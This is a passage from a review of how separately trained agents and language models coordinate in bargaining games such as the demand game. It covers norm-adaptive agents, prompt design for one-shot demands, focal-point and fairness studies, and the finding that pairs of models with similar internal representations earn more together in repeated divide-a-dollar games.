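Tit-for-tat agents failed for different reasons in the two bargaining problems. In the concert game, they didn't treat a mismatch as defection and had no other rule for responding to it, so they kept choosing different composers. In the modified Coin Game, they mistakenly treated a partner with a different standard of fairness as a defector and punished it.

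Stastny and colleagues' remedy was to give each agent a set of acceptable welfare functions. The agent starts with one of them. If its partner's behaviour fits a different function, it draws again from its set, and it punishes only behaviour that fits none of the functions it recognises. The paper calls such agents norm-adaptive. Their scores in the modified Coin Game were:

| Functions one player accepts | Partner accepts total payoff only | Partner accepts inequality-averse only | Partner accepts both |
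|---|---|---|---|
| Total payoff only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequality-averse only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Making either player flexible raised the worst pairing's score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91. In the concert game, the players failed to coordinate only when their two sets had no function in common.

The same two inflexible agents score 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 in the other. The paper doesn't discuss this difference, which probably arises because each player insists on the norm that favours itself in the first arrangement and offers the norm that favours its partner in the second. The demand game has the same asymmetry, since two agents that both concede still collect 8 units, whereas two that both insist on 6 collect nothing.

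### The price of being flexible

An agent that accepts both norms will follow its partner's preferred norm if the partner accepts only that one. Developers therefore have a reason to make their agents stubborn, but how much an agent loses by being stubborn depends on how stubborn the others are.

Suppose two agents in the ten-unit game recognise both (6,4) and (4,6), and after every mismatch each draws one of them again. Let $p$ be the chance that agent 1 draws the split giving itself 6, and $q$ the chance that agent 2 draws that same split. They agree on any given draw with probability $pq+(1-p)(1-q)$, and agent 1 ends up with 6 with probability

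$$\frac{pq}{pq+(1-p)(1-q)}$$

| Agent 1 draws its own favourite | Agent 2 draws its own favourite | Chance that agent 1 gets 6 | Average number of failed rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 50% | 90% | 1 |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 4.6 |

A stubborn agent gets a larger share against an even-handed partner without wasting more rounds. Two stubborn agents gain nothing over two even-handed ones and waste several more rounds, nearly all of them in collisions. The developers therefore face much the same choice as their agents, between stubbornness, which helps only if the other side is even-handed, and even-handedness, which is safe.

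Stastny and colleagues also show a limit to how well inflexible agents can do. If an agent's norm is an equilibrium, a partner that follows another norm earns no more than it would have by going along. Two agents that each insist on 6 can therefore earn at most 4 each, and any agent that lets its partner earn more by holding out is exploitable.

In the ten-unit game, agents can reach this limit by falling back on the wasteful convention after a disagreement. The partner then averages 4 at best, so it gains nothing by provoking a disagreement, and the pair collects 8 units instead of 0. Harsher enforcement does worse, because if both agents respond to a broken norm by demanding 6 from then on, they never stop punishing each other.

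Results from other bargaining games fit this trade-off. Li and Wellman compared 17 methods on Deal or No Deal, where all the items together were worth 10 to each player. Two of the methods were simple strategies. The tough one never accepted an offer and always proposed what was best for itself, while the soft one accepted every offer. The tough strategy was the best reply to the soft one, but against the whole field it averaged 4.0 without time pressure and 2.7 with it. The soft strategy averaged 3.8 without time pressure and 4.4 with it. Every trained method averaged more than 5.3 in both versions.

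Training can make agents less exploitable without fully protecting them. Piche and colleagues trained language models to cooperate with fair partners and resist greedy ones. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents still earned less than their greedy partners, 26.2 to 30.0.

### Does the problem remain when both players can take 5?

The demand game between identical players is symmetric, so welfare functions mostly don't conflict. The egalitarian and Nash functions are both maximized at 5–5. The utilitarian function ranks 5–5 and 6–4 equally because both total 10 units, but it gives neither player a reason to insist on 6. Developers who agreed to be impartial could settle on 5 without discussing it.

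Symmetry also singles out 5–5 if the players can't tell their roles apart. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) discusses a coordination game with several colours, all but one of them interchangeable. Players who can't distinguish the interchangeable colours do best by both choosing red, the one that differs. The same reasoning rules out (6,4) and (4,6) in the ten-unit game, since nothing determines who gets 6. Of the equilibria in which both players use the same strategy, 5–5 gives each player 5 and all the others give each player 4.

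But learners don't necessarily follow this reasoning. Stastny and colleagues note that unmodified LOLA would also fail to coordinate in the symmetric concert game, even though a fair solution is available. The independent learners in the opening example have no welfare function to disagree about. They make incompatible demands because their training histories differ. The 2021 result is therefore a warning about separate training in the demand game, but its remedy addresses a disagreement that needn't exist there. Agents would coordinate if they all accepted only a 5–5 split.

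Two methods for making separate runs agree come from games in which all players share one payoff, and neither applies directly to demand games. Other-Play randomly relabels interchangeable options during training so that agents can't come to rely on one of them. *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (2026) extends it to agents with separate rewards, in a setting where the two possible guesses are interchangeable. Demands of 4 and 6 aren't interchangeable, but the players are, so a developer could train one policy for both seats. Without memory, that policy can't learn to demand 6 in one seat and 4 in the other, but it can still get stuck in the wasteful convention if it rarely tries 5. Self-play and cross-play would then both yield 8, so the test would show no gap between them.

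The other method rewards agents for keeping their choices random. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) proves that, in games with a shared payoff, a large enough bonus for randomness leads every run of a simple policy-gradient learner to the same policy. After training, developers can recover some of the lost performance by having agents always choose their most likely action. In the ten-unit game, the outcome would depend on the size of the bonus. With a bonus weight of $\tau$, agents whose policies have settled choose each demand with probability proportional to $e^{u/\tau}$, where $u$ is the demand's average payoff. When both agents behave alike, 5 is the most likely demand if $\tau$ is below about 2.3. Above that, the partner is so unpredictable that 4 becomes the most likely demand, and if both agents always choose it, 2 units go unclaimed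 each round.

### Cross-play studies since 2021

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament that showed the same contrast between the prisoner's dilemma and bargaining. The agent used a learning rule that the researchers had obtained by training. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents whose rules came from different seeds learned to cooperate about as well as exact copies, which reached 99.8 percent cooperation by the final rounds.

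The tournament also included Chicken, where two drivers choose whether to swerve or go straight. Each gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. As with demands of 4 and 6, each player wants to be tough only if the other yields. The agent, whose rule came from the prisoner's dilemma, mostly crashed against two methods that had learned to exploit simpler learners. It averaged 1.52 a round across all its opponents, less than the 2 each player would average if both chose by tossing a coin.

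This only partly supports the 2021 finding. The crashes were between agents trained with different methods that kept learning during the tournament, whereas Stastny and colleagues paired frozen agents trained with the same method. The two exploitative methods also had the lowest self-play scores in Chicken, so their failure was already visible in self-play. Chicken also rewards joint restraint more than the demand game does, because two drivers who swerve earn the highest possible total.

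*Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (Huh and Mohapatra, 2025) provides evidence that separately trained agents can coordinate. Huh and Mohapatra fine-tuned a language model, Gemma 3 12B, in separate runs and paired players from different runs in several games, including Chicken and a concert-style game. The players reached the intended equilibria after two rounds of conversation. Conversation alone wasn't enough in Chicken, where players discussed sensible plans but failed to carry them out until another fine-tuned model could add short statements to their instructions. All the runs started from the same model and had the same stated training goal, so these agents had much more in common than two companies' products might.

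Exchanging offers can partly replace conversation. In Li and Wellman's comparison, the best reply to some self-play methods was often the same method, even though each method's score was averaged over ten separate runs. Agents from different runs must therefore have bargained fairly well with one another. In Deal or No Deal, players can reject a proposal and try again before anyone loses the whole resource, which silent players in the demand game can't do.

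Agents don't always do better in self-play than with other partners. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), mixed pairs of language models were more efficient than pairs of copies when their goals conflicted most. Copies of a general-purpose model haven't practised a convention together, so they have less to lose from a change of partner than jointly trained agents do. Joint training can also lead to poor outcomes even when agents keep their training partners. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that when one policy learned to bargain on both sides, it settled on a one-sided outcome with a lower total payoff than the untrained model achieved.

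## Asking language models for a single demand

A general-purpose language model can play a demand game against a new partner. In a single round it has no history to react to, so its demand depends on its earlier training and on the wording of the request. Small differences between models' demands can greatly reduce their payoffs.

Suppose 90 percent of models ask for 5 units out of 10 and the other 10 percent ask for 6. If models meet at random, both ask for 5 in 81 percent of pairs (0.9 × 0.9), and only those pairs earn anything. A model that asks for 6 gets nothing with any partner, and a model that asks for 5 averages 4.5 units. If the other 10 percent asked for 4 instead, every pair would earn something and only 2 percent of the resource would go to waste. The average demand is 5.1 in the first case and 4.9 in the second, so a study that reported only averages would make the two look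 almost the same.

How often a model succeeds with a copy of itself also depends on how the 6s are spread across models. If every model asks for 6 a tenth of the time, two copies of the same model succeed in 81 percent of rounds, as often as two different models do. If one model in ten always asks for 6, the other nine always succeed with their own copies and the tenth never does. An experimenter can only tell these cases apart by collecting many answers from each model.

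### How to ask

The prompt should give the rules and as little else as possible. For example, it could read, "There are 10 tokens. You and another participant each ask for a whole number of them, without seeing the other's request. If the requests total 10 or less, you each get what you asked for. If not, you both get nothing. You will do this once. How many do you ask for?"

This wording leaves out the name of the game because the name could lead the model to repeat what it has read about the game. The prisoner's dilemma prompt in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) named the game and stated its equilibrium, which the paper acknowledges as a confound. Another prompt in that study used the title "Two-Player Decision Task" and gave only the payoffs. Even a short introduction can give a hint, as in *BehaviorBench* (2026), a benchmark of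 behavioural-science tasks whose prompts begin by telling the model that it is playing an economics game.

The request should also say that there is only one round. A player who expects more rounds may open low as a gesture or high as a threat, so the first demand in a repeated game is only a rough substitute for a demand in a single-round game. In one game run by Potter and colleagues, the model Phi-3-medium opened by asking for 40 cents of a dollar because, it said, both players might otherwise ask for the whole dollar. But if its partner did ask for the whole dollar, a demand of 40 cents would fail too. A model's stated reason is worth recording, but it may not be what produced the demand.

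Four further variations help to show what lies behind a demand:

- Resource size. With 11 indivisible units there is no equal split. A model that rounds half up to 6 will collide with every copy of itself, while one that rounds down to 5 will waste a single unit. A size such as 137 separates models that work out half from models that say 50 out of habit.
- The list of options. In the ten-unit game, 5 is half of the resource but also the middle of the three options. If the options are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the middle one is 4, half is still 5, and the fixed-demand equilibria are the same as before.
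- Labels and roles. The other player could be "Participant 365", "Employee 47" or another AI system, and the tokens could be hours on a shared machine. The order of the options should vary as well.
- Values. A unit could be worth more to one player than to the other.

Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, show why testing a single wording is not enough. They described each of seven one-shot tasks, including the dictator and ultimatum games, in many ways without changing the payoffs. For each language model, they fitted a simple statistical model to predict its choices from the payoffs, using some of the descriptions. They then tested it on a held-out description against a statistical model fitted directly to that description. The first often predicted worse, so the wording must have affected the choices. The five language models included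 Llama-3.1-70B and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which was more consistent than the others. The demand game was not among the seven tasks, but wording probably affects choices there too.

Sample size matters most when high demands are rare. If a model asks for 6 a tenth of the time, 59 percent of five-answer tests will contain no 6. With 100 answers, the observed share of 6s will usually fall between 4 and 16 percent, so the estimated success rate for two copies of the model could still be anywhere from about 71 to 92 percent.

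### What recent models ask for

There still seems to be no single-round result for models released in 2026. The closest evidence comes from Affonso, whose comparison includes Claude Opus 4.6. Pairs played the strict demand game with 100 tokens for ten rounds, and the published figures average over those rounds.

Anthropic's models demanded between 32 and 41 percent of the tokens on average, and OpenAI's newest models demanded more. Based on these averages, two Anthropic models playing each other were more likely to waste tokens by asking for too little than by together asking for more than the total.

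Caution about collisions is a more likely explanation for such low demands than generosity alone. As proposers in the ultimatum game, Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 percent and kept 50 to 60 percent for themselves. A model that simply liked to give money away should have kept less than half in both games. However, a proposer also risks losing everything if the responder refuses, and the role of proposer might itself lead a model to claim more.

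The study ran 51,906 trials, but the numbers for individual models are less certain than that total suggests. The 16 mostly cheaper models played five trials against each partner in each game. The nine frontier models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, played only against preset strategies, with one trial against each, so their average demands partly reflect how those strategies behaved.

Affonso also compared model generations, mostly in games about cooperation such as the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent over four generations of Google's Flash models. The models' average demands did not depend on how often they cooperated, so a developer has to test a new version's demands directly.

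### Three reasons to ask for half

A model might ask for 5 because it favours equal payoffs. It might instead predict that its partner will ask for 5, in which case asking for 5 is also the most profitable choice. Or it might repeat the usual answer to a familiar textbook problem without weighing either consideration. These explanations give the same answer in the ordinary game, but different ones when the task changes:

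| Task | Strong taste for equal payoffs | Own payoff, given a prediction | Recalled answer of "half" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ten-unit game | asks for 5 | asks for 5 if it expects 5 | asks for 5 |
| Same game, but the partner has already asked for 4 | asks for 4 | asks for 6 | asks for 5 |
| 12 units, each worth twice as much to the partner | asks for 8 | asks for 12 minus the demand it expects | asks for 6 |
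| Model divides $100 alone, and each dollar it gives away becomes $4 | keeps $80 | keeps $100 | keeps $50 |

The task in the second row distinguishes all three only if the preference for equality is strong. Asking for 4 leaves unclaimed two units that the partner could not have had anyway, so a player who mildly prefers equality might still take them.

The last task avoids this problem because it is a dictator game, in which one player decides and the other can't respond. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes the ordinary dictator game as a pure measure of concern for others, because the recipient can't punish a selfish choice. The version with the multiplier comes from the prompts in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026). A model that gives away $20 leaves both players with $80, while one that gives away $50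 leaves its partner with $200. Giving away everything produces the highest total, $400, so the model's choice can also reveal a preference for efficiency.

To test the prediction explanation, an experimenter could ask the model to predict its partner's demand, with points for accuracy, and in a separate conversation ask it to make its own demand. The experimenter would then repeat both steps with a different description of the partner. If the predictions change and the demands change accordingly, prediction explains at least part of the behaviour.

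Neither Affonso nor Dong and colleagues ran all of these tests on the demand game, and the focal-point study below didn't either. Affonso planned to vary the cover stories, goals and personalities in the prompts but did not do so at scale. So it is still unclear why a model asks for 5 when it does.

### Evidence from focal points

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, come closest to separating preference from prediction. They reused 28 multiple-choice questions that researchers had earlier put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, such as a choice between five times of the week. The questions came with three different instructions:

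- "Pick": choose any option and earn its points.
- "Guess": earn points only by naming what a partner picked.
- "Coordinate": earn points only if both players choose the same option.

This is a pure coordination game, not a demand game, because both players always want the same outcome. Each model answered each question 90 times, in three random orders of the options. If $n_j$ of the $n$ answers name option $j$ and there are $m$ options, the score is

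$$m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{n_j(n_j-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

The sum is the chance that two randomly chosen answers match. Random answers score about 1 and complete agreement scores $m$. The averages under plain wording were as follows, with the answers pooled within each family of models:

| Questions and instruction | People | Llama models (70B) | Qwen models (72B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
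| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People agreed much more when they were trying to coordinate than when they simply picked. The models' scores changed far less. The models already agreed when the task gave them no reason to, which suggests that their agreement came mostly from shared tendencies and only a little from reasoning about the partner. If this carries over to the demand game, two models might both demand 5 because each would choose 5 regardless of its partner.

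Shared habits help less when the partner has different ones. People clearly did better than a pool of models from different families on the Nottingham questions under "guess" and "coordinate". Mixing answers from GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, with people's answers lowered the people's "coordinate" score on those questions by 0.87. On one question, people mostly chose to win money, while the models most often chose chocolate.

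The models also favoured options in the middle of a set and sometimes chose the first one listed. In the ten-unit game, a preference for the middle would favour 5 even if fairness played no role. A population in which everyone asked for 6 would get the highest possible score on this measure of agreement but earn nothing, because any two demands would add up to more than ten.

### Do models prefer equal payoffs?

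Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested models' preferences without a bargaining partner. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama3-70b and Gemini 1.5 Pro ten allocation problems that people had answered in an earlier study, and asked each model for the fairest allocation 100 times per problem. In most of the problems the model acted as an outside planner, so it did not have to predict another player's demand or risk the combined demands exceeding the resource.

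The problems were harder than splitting ten identical units because people valued the goods differently. In the researchers' illustration, Ann and Bob (the names are added here) value three indivisible goods like this:

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 45 | 20 | 35 |
| Bob | 35 | 40 | 25 |

The planner can give Ann and Bob equal payoffs only by giving good 3 to Ann and good 1 to Bob and throwing good 2 away, which leaves each with 35. Giving good 1 to Ann and the rest to Bob yields 45 and 65, the best result for the worse-off person. Giving Ann goods 1 and 3 and Bob good 2 yields 80 and 40, the highest total at 120. A demand of 5 in the ten-unit game doesn't show which of these standards a model follows, since a 5–5 split meets all three.

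People often chose the most equal allocation, but the models rarely did unless it was also envy-free (nobody would prefer someone else's share to their own). When the problem included money that could have made the payoffs more equal, only GPT-4o made much use of it. These results are evidence against a strong general preference for equal payoffs in these 2024 models.

However, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently chose the equal allocation when they could select from a menu of options. They may have favored equality but failed to find the equal allocation without a menu, or the menu may have made that option more prominent. A demand-game test should therefore use both open questions and menus.

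### What moves models away from an equal split

Like unequal values, a model's own role affects how it divides a resource. Hosseini and Khanna found that all four models changed their allocations when they would receive a share themselves, whereas the role had no significant effect on people. A model's advice on how two others should divide ten units is therefore weak evidence of what it would ask for itself. The models also tended to maximise total value unless instructed to be fair, and giving them personas that cared about a particular kind of fairness did not make them follow it consistently.

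Aharon and colleagues tested competitive instructions in the Bargaining Table, a one-shot game with discs of different values scattered on a board. Two players, who can't communicate, each assign every disc to themselves or the other player. If they agree on a disc, the chosen player gets its value. If they disagree, each loses 20 percent of that value. The game is closer to a demand game than the multiple-choice questions are, because both players would like the same discs. But players lose much less from a disagreement than from a collision in a demand game, and the position of a disc suggests who should have it.

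Two GPT-oss models played against choices that researchers had recorded from students. The average payoffs were:

| Instruction to the model | Smaller model (20B) | Its human partner | Larger model (120B) | Its human partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 18.8 | 28.5 | 32.0 |
| Maximise your own payoff | 25.3 | 15.0 | 27.3 | 31.5 |
| Maximise the joint payoff | 29.9 | 18.1 | 29.1 | 32.9 |

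Telling a model to maximise its own payoff made it earn less, presumably because it claimed discs that its partner also claimed and both were penalised. The loss was small for the larger model, but in the strict demand game a single excessive claim would leave both players with nothing.

More reasoning does not reliably help players find a compatible outcome. Raising the reasoning effort of the GPT-oss models did not improve their coordination on the multiple-choice questions and did not reliably raise their payoffs in the Bargaining Table. At high effort, the larger model often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list.

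Reasoning seems to make models more consistent in choices that involve no other player. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models on gambles and other decisions, with and without written reasoning before the answer. With reasoning, models followed the standard axioms of rational choice more closely and, without other instructions, tended to maximise their expected gain. The small model Qwen3-4B switched sharply from the safe payment to the gamble once the gamble was worth more on average.

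In a demand game, a model that reasons this way would ask for 6 if it were confident that its partner would cautiously ask for 4. Reasoning could therefore make habitual equal splits less common, especially against partners known to ask for less than half.

Emotional prompts also had large effects on gambling. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to act afraid, it almost never gambled, and when they told it to act angry, it sometimes gambled even when the safe payment was worth more. Changing the model's internal activations had milder effects. By analogy, a frightened persona might demand 4 and an angry one 6, but this would need testing.

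These experiments vary what goods are worth and how the model is instructed, so they don't show how it would treat unequal needs or contributions. People consider both when they divide resources, according to earlier research that Hosseini and Khanna review. A simple test would be to tell two models that one of them produced 7 of the 10 units and the other produced 3. If both divide by contribution, they ask for 7 and 3 and claim all 10 units. If the larger contributor asks for 7 while the other asks for an equal share of 5, their demands exceed the 10 units. If each follows the norm that favours its partner, they ask for 5 and 3 and leave 2 units unclaimed.

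## Running repeated bargaining between language models

Two language models that play several rounds together can correct a poor first demand. Suppose one asks for 4 units out of 10 and the other asks for 5, which leaves 1 unit unclaimed. If each then adds the whole missing unit to its demand, they ask for 5 and 6, which is more than the 10 available. If each adds half of it, they ask for 4.5 and 5.5, which uses the whole resource and still gives more to the model that opened higher. The final split therefore depends on the models' opening demands and how they adjust them.

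### Five rounds of divide-a-dollar

The closest evidence comes from Potter and colleagues, who tested 276 pairings of 23 language models. The models have between 1 and 72 billion parameters and are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Each pair played at least four separate games of five rounds.

The model makes its first demand from a prompt that gives the rules and an instruction to maximise the money it receives, but doesn't mention later rounds. After each round, the model gets its partner's demand and reasoning, its own payoff and its running total. None of the prompts identify the last round.

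The paper prints two rounds between Phi-3-medium, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with 1 billion:

| Round | Phi-3-medium asks for | Gemma 3 1B asks for | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.40 | $0.50 | $0.90 | Both are paid, and $0.10 goes unclaimed |
| 2 | $0.45 | $0.75 | $1.20 | Both get nothing |

Phi-3-medium raised its demand by half of the unclaimed money. If Gemma had done the same, they would have asked for 45 and 55 cents and used the whole dollar. Instead, Gemma asked for 75 cents, which would have pushed the total over a dollar even if Phi-3-medium had stayed at 40. The paper includes this exchange as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

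### Measuring how alike two models are

Potter and colleagues wanted to know whether a model does better with partners that resemble it internally. To measure resemblance separately from the games, they gave every model the same set of texts, such as 1,000 passages from WikiText (a collection of Wikipedia articles). They then recorded the numbers each layer of the network produced at the last word or word fragment of each text.

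They compared these numbers using centered kernel alignment, or CKA. Let $X$ hold the numbers from one layer of the first model, with one row per text, and let $Y$ hold the numbers from one layer of the second model. After subtracting the mean from each column, the standard linear version is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

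where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. It is high when texts that are close together in one model's numbers are also close together in the other's. The two layers can have different widths, because the score compares relationships between texts and doesn't match individual numbers.

The main similarity score for a pair of models is the average CKA over every combination of a layer from one and a layer from the other. Even a model paired with itself scores below 1, because its early layers differ from its late ones. On the WikiText passages, scores ranged from 0.106 for two sizes of Gemma 3 to 0.92 for Phi-4 paired with itself. Models from the same family were usually more similar than the two Gemma models.

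### Similar models earn more together

The researchers then estimated how earnings depend on similarity:

$$Y_{ij}=\alpha+\beta\,\text{CKA}_{ij}+u_i+v_j+\epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $Y_{ij}$ is a player's total over five rounds, $\beta$ is the slope and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is the remaining error. The terms $u_i$ and $v_j$ account for each model's general tendencies. Without them, a model that always earned little and happened to be unlike the others could create a false link between similarity and earnings.

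The slope was positive for all four sets of texts:

| Texts used to measure similarity | Predicted total at zero similarity | Increase per unit of similarity | 95% interval for the increase | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | $1.47 | $0.44 | $0.21 to $0.67 | 29.9% |
| School maths problems | $1.66 | $0.25 | $0.08 to $0.43 | 15.3% |
| Competition maths problems | $1.63 | $0.26 | $0.08 to $0.44 | 16.2% |
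| Questions that test truthfulness | $1.64 | $0.23 | $0.04 to $0.41 | 13.7% |

No two pairs in the study differ by a whole unit of similarity. Over the range of similarity that Potter and colleagues observed on the Wikipedia passages, predicted earnings rise from $1.52 to $1.87, or about 24 percent. Summarising the same scores by matching each layer with its most similar layer in the other model gives a smaller rise, from $1.60 to $1.81, or about 13 percent, so the size of the increase is less certain than its direction.

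These totals are low. Two players who each earn $1.87 collect 75 percent of the money, so even the most similar pairs would do worse, on average, than two players who follow the simple, cautious rule of always asking for 40 cents, which collects 80 percent. Pairs at the bottom of the range would collect only 61 percent.

The researchers tested whether the result arises because similar models make similar demands. They added the absolute gap between the two models' demands to the regression. The slope for similarity stayed at 0.435, and the gap had no clear effect. They concluded that similar behaviour doesn't drive the result.

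That conclusion is too strong, because the gap is a poor measure of whether demands fit together. Two demands of 60 cents have no gap but earn nothing, while demands of 60 and 40 cents have a 20-cent gap and use the whole dollar. Payoffs depend only on the demands, so similarity between the models can raise earnings only by changing their demands. The control shows that the relevant change isn't in the size of the gap. The total of the two demands, and how it changes from round to round, would be more informative.

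The result still held in other checks. The slope was 0.45 after allowing for the difference in the two models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and problem solving, and 0.47 when the researchers repeated the games with less randomness in the models' answers. It was steepest for similarity in the first third of the layers (0.60) and shallowest for the last third (0.14), which the researchers take as a sign that a shared grasp of words and meanings helps. But these slopes are per unit of similarity, so the early layers would also have a steeper slope if their similarity varied less between pairs.

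Similar models may do better because they use words in the same way and so can interpret each other's written reasoning. An experimenter could test this by hiding the reasoning and showing only the demands. If similar models then lost their advantage, they would have been coordinating through text. If they kept it, a better explanation would be that they start with compatible tendencies or adjust in compatible ways.

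The study also can't show whether larger, newer models behave the same way, because its largest model has 72 billion parameters and it includes none of the leading closed models. Five rounds are too few to tell a convention from a habit, since two models that each ask for 50 cents five times may never have reacted to each other. Telling the two apart would require a longer game and the forced-deviation test described earlier.

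### Opening offers and the final split

Suppose both players always correct half of any error, as Phi-3-medium did when it saw the unclaimed 10 cents. If they open with demands of $d_1$ and $d_2$ dollars, their next demands add up to exactly one dollar, and player 1's share from then on is

$$s_1=\frac12+\frac{d_1-d_2}{2}$$

The difference between the two players' opening demands persists through the rest of the game. Against a partner that opens at 40 cents, a player that opens at 60 earns $3.00 over five rounds. A player that opens by demanding the whole dollar earns nothing in the first round but 80 cents in each of the next four, for a total of $3.20. The advantage of the aggressive opening would grow in a longer game.

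This rule is only an illustration, but opening moves also have lasting effects in other games. In *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025), leading models of late 2025 haggled over the price of an item. The seller knew what the item cost to produce, the buyer knew what it was worth to them, and both gained at any price in between. In 100 games between copies of the same model, the seller's first price correlated strongly with the final price, at about 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

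The researchers call this anchoring, a bias in which the first number someone hears pulls their later judgement toward it. The correlation alone doesn't establish a bias. If the item cost 30 to produce and is worth 70 to the buyer, a buyer who accepts an opening price of 55 gains 15. If every buyer accepted the first price, the correlation would be perfect without any buyer having misjudged anything. Replacing the seller's opening price with a random one would be a better test. The distinction matters little for the division, since in both cases the player that opens largely decides the price.

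The sellers' opening prices also varied less than their costs, which ranged from 20 to 40. Many sellers opened at 50 whatever their cost. Ríos and colleagues see this as a second kind of anchoring, on generic prices. Since 50 happens to be halfway between the average cost of 30 and the buyers' average value of 70, opening there produced a roughly even split on average but favoured one side or the other in individual games.

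When the researchers widened the gap between the seller's cost and the buyer's value, copies of the same model divided the gains differently. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, sellers earned more than buyers until the gains reached about 50, after which buyers earned more. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the switch came at about 65. A seller that always added about 25 to its cost would produce the Claude pattern, because 25 is more than half of a small gain and less than half of a large one. The model doesn't seem to follow an equal-split rule in either case.

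Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, found a similar dependence on opening moves in two games, described below, where agents chose simultaneously instead of haggling. The agents ran on Google's Gemini Pro. When the prompt told them to maximise their total over many rounds, they changed their choices very slowly, and their behaviour depended on their random first move. In a demand game, changing this slowly would help a pair that opened with compatible demands, but a pair that opened with incompatible ones would keep failing to agree.

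### Whether the stronger model takes more

The price-haggling game offers some support for the idea that stronger models win. Each of the six models played 120 games as a seller and 120 as a buyer, spread evenly over all six opponents. The item cost 40 to produce and was worth 60 to the buyer, so a price of 50 would have divided the gain equally. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that tended to earn more than its opponents in both roles, while GPT-4.1 mini did poorly in both.

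General ability was a poor predictor of bargaining results. According to Ríos and colleagues, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini score similarly on general benchmarks, but GPT-4.1 bargained much better. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the second-highest earnings as a seller but clearly underperformed as a buyer, so skill at defending a high price evidently doesn't guarantee skill at resisting one.

The researchers also report that some models consistently beat others across their three games, which include a multi-turn ultimatum game and an exchange of resources. In the exchange game, a player's score is the change in the number of items it holds. Trades only move items between the players, so one player gains exactly as many items as the other loses, and either player can guarantee a score of zero by refusing every trade. A model that regularly loses this game is therefore accepting trades that lower its score,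 whereas a player who gets 4 out of 10 units in a demand game is still better off than with no agreement.

In the strict demand game, predicting the partner well doesn't by itself bring a larger share. Against a simple partner that always demands 6, a model that predicts every demand correctly can avoid collisions, but it can get at most 4.

Models' habits may therefore matter more than their ability when they can't exchange offers or arguments. In Affonso's comparison, OpenAI's newest models demanded a larger share on average than Anthropic's did. If those averages carry over to games between the two, OpenAI's models would usually take more, but that would be little evidence of which company's models reason better. The similarity study's control for MMLU scores doesn't show whether the higher-scoring model in a pair got more, only that pairs with unequal scores earned about as much as evenly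 matched pairs.

### Cooperation in games where restraint pays

Yao and colleagues are more optimistic about cooperation. In their resource-allocation game, each agent submits a bid, pays it, and receives a share of the resource in proportion to its bid. If two agents each value the whole resource at 2 and bid $x_1$ and $x_2$, agent 1 earns

$$\pi_1=\frac{2x_1}{x_1+x_2}-x_1$$

Lowering both bids by the same factor leaves the shares unchanged and saves both agents money:

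| Bids | Agent 1 earns | Agent 2 earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 (the Nash equilibrium) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.57 | 1.13 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 and 0.35 (close to agent 2's best reply) | 0.34 | 1.21 |

The second game was Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total production rises. Here too, firms earn more if they all limit production, though each could gain by producing more.

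The agents' behavior depended heavily on the prompt. When instructed to consider only the current round, they converged on the Nash equilibrium. When not given the number of rounds, they behaved erratically, as if switching between short-term and long-term play. They reached the best joint outcome in the allocation game after receiving a prompt with an explanation that lower bids would benefit everyone and advice to signal with a low bid, match a cooperative partner and punish an exploitative one.

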